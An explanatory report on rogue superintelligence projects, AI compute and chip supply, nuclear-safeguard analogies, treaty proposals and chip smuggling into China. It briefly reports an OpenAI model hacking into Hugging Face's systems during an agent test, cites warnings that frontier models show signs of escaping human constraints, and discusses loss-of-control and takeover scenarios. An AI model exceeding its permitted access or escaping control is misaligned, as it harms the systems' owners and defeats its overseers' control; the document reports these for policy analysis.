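# Rogue superintelligence projects and the spread of advanced AI to states and non-state actors

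## What a frontier AI project needs, and how nuclear weapons are kept from spreading

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, and no treaty limits attempts to build one. A rogue superintelligence project is an attempt that breaks a rule binding on the state, company or group behind it, or that other states have strong reason to treat as hostile. Those behind it may also try to hide it. The size of the risk depends a good deal on what it takes to build a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) and who has the means. Proposals for catching a rogue project borrow many of their terms from the rules that keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

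Frontier models are improving quickly. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the best score on an index of many capability tests has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models of the older kind gained about 6 points a year. Developers also use these models to build the next ones. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so a project's speed depends partly on how good its existing models are.

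### Training a model and running it

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The developer pays for training before anyone can use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users or running copies. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

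Both activities take a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference for roughly a billion users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 the larger share went to research and development, and most of that was used for experiments rather than final training runs. A frontier project therefore needs much more computing power than its largest training run uses.

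### Compute and how to measure it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure their total computing power. Computing power is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip released in 2022) that would provide the same amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

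A small calculation connects chips to FLOP. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, count about 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each capable of some 1.5 to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, as 460,000 H100-equivalents. That puts one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that they reach 40% of their peak. The total is then:

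100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With 16-bit numbers, the same chips manage about half as many operations a second, and the total falls to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For comparison, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

Another known weakness of the measure is that it counts only arithmetic, while inference speed also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to the November 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. FLOP remain a fair guide to the size of a training run, but counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how many copies of a model newer chips could run.

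### The other inputs

Chips are the largest expense. Together with the computing time to run them, they made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* has a breakdown. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the 100,000 chips in the example would cost $3.4 billion. Companies stopped using half of the leading chip designs for frontier training within 3.9 years of release, although they still use them for other work.

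The chips also need electricity. Berg and Ho allow 10,200 watts for a server of eight H100s and another 10% for the facility around it, so the example run would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Developers put the chips in data centres, large buildings with their own cooling and heavy grid connections. The biggest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A site that draws a gigawatt takes around two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images and building permits, and its data so far cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

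Algorithms, data and staff are harder to count. Algorithms here means the model's design and training methods, and better ones get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. Good data can substitute for scale to some extent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's AI institute, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 but reached comparable results on several tests because its developers carefully pruned and selected their data. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists argue that compute is the best basis for outside checks because chips are physical objects that others can detect, count and withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

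Money cannot fully make up for a shortage of skilled staff or time. Berg and Ho asked what the United States could build if it pooled its AI chips in one national project and spent as large a share of its economy as it did on the Apollo programme, which would be about $244 billion a year. They estimated that the project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, on roughly 27 million H100-equivalents drawing 7.4 gigawatts. The projection dates from mid-2025 and assumes full political support. Berg and Ho warned that a jump of that size would require many time-consuming intermediate experiments, and pointed to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model whose training took longer, and far more human effort, than its developers had expected.

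### Who holds the chips

AI chip production depends on very few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI, the four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, by value.

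The United States has used this concentration to restrict China's chip supply, with broad controls since October 2022. It and its allies also control exports of the machines and components used to make chips. China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

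Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The American and Chinese shares depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute.

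Those last figures imply a Chinese stock of around 2 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates about 2.8 million in April 2026. Two analysts worked separately, one adding up every source of supply and the other working back from what China's models must need. Their results nearly matched, but they were confident in the number only to within a factor of ten. Rented compute probably explains much of the gap with Epoch AI's figure. At the time, ChinaTalk believed that Chinese firms got more than a third of their compute through remote access to data centres abroad, and without that share its total drops below 1.9 million.

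ChinaTalk has since revised the rented share to about a fifth in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, though the share is a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models. A rule the US Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, but enforcement is uncertain.

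At the end of 2025, five companies that build frontier models together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimates, which have wide margins, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The rest of the world's AI computing power runs recommendation systems, cloud services and other companies' models, and much of it belongs to firms that have no frontier model of their own.

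### Fissile material and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts," referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, quotes the line in the magazine Asterisk.

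A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Robichaud calls the limiting factor for anyone who wants a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile kind, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant, usually a large array of fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, the IAEA classes anything from 20% upwards as highly enriched, and bomb designers prefer around 90%. Plutonium forms in reactors when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Both enrichment and reprocessing have civilian uses.

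The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between states that had the bomb and states that did not. The five that had already tested one (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and promise not to pass weapons on. All other parties promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and to cooperation in developing it, and the nuclear powers undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, never did, and North Korea, which also has them, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

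Robichaud stresses that the right to peaceful uses lets a state run its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and so come very close to a weapon, without breaking any of its obligations. Exporting states have tried to limit this. Since the 1970s the main suppliers have kept a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they export only if the buyer accepts IAEA checks, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporters, has added guidelines for equipment and software with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

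### Safeguards, significant quantities and timely detection

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three objectives in such a state: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The basic method is accountancy. Operators record what nuclear material enters, leaves and remains in a plant, and inspectors measure samples to check those records. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA aims for credible assurance, not certainty, and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from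 breaking the agreement.

Monitoring declared nuclear sites is much easier than finding undeclared ones. After finding undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states, but could conclude this only for declared material in another 61.

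The IAEA uses two concepts, significant quantity and timely detection, to plan inspections that meet these objectives. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacture, unlike a critical mass, which is the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction. Timely detection means finding a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. To judge how long that takes, the IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is the time needed to make a bomb's metal parts from each form of material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also gives target detection times for states where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared activities.

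| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or unused mixed fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (for example, 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

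The conversion times are based on the cautious assumption that the state has already built every facility, tested every process and made all the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, the targets allow more time than a state would need to convert the most dangerous material. A state that took 8 kg of plutonium metal just after an inspection could make it into weapon parts in 10 days, well within the one-month target.

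Inspectors also aim for a chosen probability of detecting a diversion. For accountancy, the 2001 glossary sets this at 90% (high) or 20% (low) for a diversion of the given size, and the choice determines how many items they sample. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. A group of expert advisers proposed these numbers in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

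## What would make a superintelligence project rogue

People call superintelligence projects rogue for different reasons. A project may break the law of the country where it operates. The state behind it may have broken a treaty it joined, or may never have joined the treaty. Its backers may hide its existence or scale. It may also be hostile, either because its backers want to dominate other states or because they are knowingly putting those states in grave danger.

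A project is rogue if it breaks the law, violates a treaty or is evidently hostile. Secrecy alone does not make it rogue, and neither does staying out of a treaty. Courts and police can deal with a company that breaks the law, but a state that never joined a treaty has made no promise that others can hold it to.

### Four hard cases

The treaty columns in this table assume a future ban on superintelligence.

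| Project | Unlawful at home? | In breach of a treaty? | Outside a treaty? | Covert? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret government project that breaks no rule | No | No | Yes, if one exists | Yes | Outsiders cannot easily tell |
| A company that defies its own state | Yes | Only if its state is a member and tolerates it | Only if its state has not joined | Probably | Not necessarily |
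| A non-party state that races openly | No | No | Yes | No | Depends on its aims and on the danger |
| A lawful national project that rivals read as a bid for dominance | No | No | Yes, if one exists | Possibly | Rivals think so |

A government that began a secret superintelligence project today would break no arms treaty, because no treaty covers superintelligence. The same was true of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Domestic law would do little to settle whether the project was rogue, since a government can often exempt its own agencies. Other states would have to judge the project by its aims, which secrecy makes harder, though they would probably find out that it existed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that the United States could hide a superintelligence project from China, because outsiders can watch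 energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity.

The simplest case of a rogue project is a company that defies its own state, but whether a company is doing so depends on the law. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the firm as above all "a superintelligence research company". No law forbids that now. If Congress banned superintelligence, OpenAI could be breaking the law without changing anything it does. Under the treaty Miotti proposes, each member would have to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory, so a government that knowingly let the company continue its work would itself be in breach.

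A state that stayed out of a ban on superintelligence and raced openly would break no promise, just as India, Israel and Pakistan broke none under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miotti would still have the ban's members respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The danger would have to justify these measures, and people disagree about how great it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no one is close to being able to control a superintelligence. If they are right, a state that races endangers everyone whatever its intentions, but if control turns out to be manageable, open racing might be no worse than other military competition.

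A lawful national project is already more than hypothetical. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called on democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". They argue that a nuclear-armed rival that took such plans seriously might rationally attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They also cite a war game in which the states falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

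Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A rival's false alarm about a project does not make the project rogue, but it may still provoke an attack. That is also a worry about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

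### Rogue projects and rogue AI

A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators, and a project that breaks no rules can produce one. In a September 2026 press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Representative Greg Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". That summer, during a test of OpenAI's agents, an OpenAI model had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no plan to attack anyone.

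The people behind a rogue project might also keep firm control of their AI and use it to coerce other countries. But a project in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman expect any race to shift money and staff from control research to capabilities research. A covert project would also have fewer outsiders to point out its mistakes.

### The rules that exist now

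There is no treaty on superintelligence, and the two leading AI powers have not gone beyond talks. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue about risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November they agreed orally that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement on television afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in written statements from the talks.

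The name of the dialogue is misleading because an official text about superintelligence may concern the AI already in use. Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the ordinary term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House says that China agreed to the change. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reported that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that Americans had "just invented SI".

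American federal law doesn't ban building superintelligence either. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets frontier developers share models with the government before release, but taking part is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some states go further. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #170* describes the Illinois bill SB 315 as a variation on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act that also requires third-party audits. These measures regulate frontier developers but don't ban them from pursuing superintelligence.

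The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, would end that freedom, but it has not become law. It would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and reviews in place. The department would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

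Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under their press release, an AI has to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The first is much broader, because a system can match people at a broad range of tasks without being much better than the best of them at anything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Raus's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion column that also criticises a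 similar British proposal by the MP Alex Sobel, complains that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. A court would need a definition before it could call a company's project unlawful.

### Who could forbid a project

A government has the clearest right to forbid a project on its own territory, and it may not need a new statute to do so. Miotti writes that when Anthropic released a scaled-back version of its Mythos model in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. States that join a treaty consent to its penalties, so other governments have a much stronger claim over them than over states that stay out.

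The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A superintelligence project is most likely to be based in the United States or China. China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should play the main role in governing AI and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Trump, by contrast, told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

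A group of willing states could act without the UN, as Miotti suggests, but China would probably deny the group's authority unless China belonged to it. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. The essay attacks "individual countries" that bypass the UN to form exclusive clubs and that repeatedly impose export controls on their own authority, and export controls are the first tool Miotti's group would use.

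Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to self-defence. They want the major powers to announce that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and to use military force if a state presses ahead. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a state will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous programme, but it doesn't establish a right to do so. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and only a very broad reading would count training a model as one. A treaty that both China and the United States had joined would provide a stronger legal basis for using force, at least against its own members.

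### Whether one project is enough

Many campaigners want a worldwide ban because they think that a single project could undo everyone else's restraint. Even if one brilliant scientist found out how to control superintelligence, Miotti argues, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with a version that could kill everyone. The full argument has three premises:

1. A project can build superintelligence even if it starts behind the leaders.
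2. Success is decisive: the builders gain overwhelming power over everyone else, or they lose control of a system that has it.
3. Someone will want to try.

Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that only rich states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build the first superintelligence. They thought the United States and its allies were uniquely well placed to do so and that China might be able to compete. The concentration of AI chips in American hands still supports this view.

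A project that stole the leader's model weights would avoid most of the cost of catching up. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Better algorithms could also reduce the resources needed. Miotti thinks that within a few years these might be too small for anyone to monitor, but gives no estimate to support this. A treaty would help a latecomer in one respect, because the leading projects would stop while it continued. It is therefore plausible that a large state could catch up, but much less plausible that a small state or a private group could.

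The claim that success would be decisive is more contested. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, military capability would have to leap very suddenly. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see where the project was heading and interfere in time. Second, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a rival could still destroy the first owner's cities. They do not argue that either condition will hold, but point out that people who want to race have to assume both.

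James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, with no chance of a realistic test, against an opponent who can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. A perfect defence faces similar problems. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AI that helps small groups make weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also give a reason to doubt the sudden leap in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect human and organisational change, more than capability, to set the pace of AI's effects.

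These objections apply mostly to the scenario in which a government uses superintelligence to conquer others. They are weaker if the builders lose control. The threat of retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, but it might not deter an AI system that nobody controls. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it more likely and worse. A leap fast enough to overwhelm every rival would leave very little time to develop new methods of control, and a system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers. They add that even a successful project would give the few people in charge an enormous advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier.

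A project that starts behind is also less likely to be decisive if it succeeds. If the leaders keep going, it will face rivals with stronger AI, who may be able to contain whatever it builds. If they stop under a treaty, nobody will have a stronger system to counter it, but the project will have to obtain chips and power while other states are looking for it. The argument is strongest when the leaders have stopped and nobody is checking the others carefully.

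### Whether anyone would want to try

Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed governments would hold back from racing to build superintelligence if they could trust others to do the same. In their example, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma because each state does best by copying the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing whatever the other does.

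Suppose a state thinks its rival is holding back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when 10*p* > *p* + 1, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). This is why Katzke and Futerman say that a treaty could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

These numbers are only illustrative, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much leaders think they would gain by racing alone. If they put that gain at 9 instead of 2, holding back is the better choice only if they think the rival is more likely than not to hold back too. At 10 or more, racing is better however much they trust the rival, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that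 a rival will build it otherwise. If the state considers defeat as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a state gains nothing by racing alone, because it dies with everyone else. They think a state that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a ban and would want to help enforce it. They observe that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies. They say that people who expect a state to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some leaders might see it that way, so they want monitoring and, if necessary, force.

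The claim is true almost by definition if "understanding" means being sure that superintelligence would be fatal. But North Korea is a poor guide. Its leaders avoided a war that would have destroyed them, but they still built nuclear weapons over the objections of nearly every other state. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would itself be fatal. Much therefore depends on what governments believe, and the best public evidence of that is what they say.

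Trump does not talk as if superintelligence would be suicide. In September 2026 he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." By November he had conceded that AI had "some bad elements" but called it "almost completely good". His words suggest that he places a high value on staying ahead, which turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

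Beijing sounds more worried. Xi said at the Washington summit that AI must always remain "under human control". Qing Yuan went further in the Qiushi essay, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated the warning on November 27 in a shorter extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

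That is a striking thing for the party's theory journal to print, but it is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits and human control of AI, along with room for industry to experiment. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and it does not propose a limit on superintelligence. Chinese officials speak of control as something governments can achieve with enough effort, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can achieve it at present. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

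People who build these systems and fear them rarely say that death is certain. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Hubinger's figure is not the risk from one particular project, so it is not exactly comparable to the 5% that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. But it is much closer to 5% than to certainty, and a government that accepted it could decide that the potential gains were worth the risk.

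## How advanced AI capabilities spread between states

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, whether they build, copy, buy or steal it. AI capabilities can spread through chips, trained model weights, a model's answers, or knowledge of how to train a model. A state may get one of these without the others.

A state with a copy of a strong AI model can use that model's capabilities but can't necessarily build a stronger one. Surpassing today's best models takes chips, data and people who know which experiments are worth running. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. A copy may be enough for cyberattacks or military planning, but a project trying to reach superintelligence first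 has to do its own research.

| Route | What the receiving state gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Models, and the skill to improve them | Whatever its own chips and staff cannot supply |
| Legal chip purchases | Compute that stays useful for years | Models and know-how |
| Smuggled chips | The same compute, at a higher price | Models, know-how and a dependable supply |
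| Rented compute | A trained model to take home | The chips |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | The weights and the training methods |
| Theft of weights | All of one model's abilities | The skill to build the next model |
| Open release | All of one model's abilities, and often published methods | Chips to run it on |
| People and ideas | Methods, and a sense of what works | Chips |

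### Building models at home

China is closest behind the United States in advanced AI, and its companies do much of the work themselves. In January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known, startled investors with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects some commentators' claim that the results were propaganda, because Western researchers reproduced DeepSeek's methods. American companies had already discovered some of these methods privately, but others were new, and DeepSeek's technical staff had studied almost entirely in China.

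Even China's independent AI development relied on American chips. By mid-2022, DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the best AI chips. Only four other companies in China had as many. China cannot yet make enough of its own chips, partly because it is short of memory. According to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

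### Buying, smuggling and renting chips

The first American controls, in October 2022, banned exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing only the connections between chips, and it soon sold China the A800 and H800, which performed nearly as well as the banned versions. CSIS reports that American officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although not all of that was for AI. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s.

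The US has since loosened the rules. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an upgraded H100. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that the new rule could let China buy up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips it could make itself this year. But Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, and the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate in April that none had bought any. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

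Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from another Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which produced the figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents, compares all three:

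| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Epoch AI worked from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted by the end of 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these: $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI discounted the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips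 may never have reached China, and then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters catch between 10% and 80% of the traffic, with 25% as the middle value. For example, if 130,000 of the alleged chips reached China and were a quarter of the traffic, the total would be 520,000, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of 530,000 for this method.

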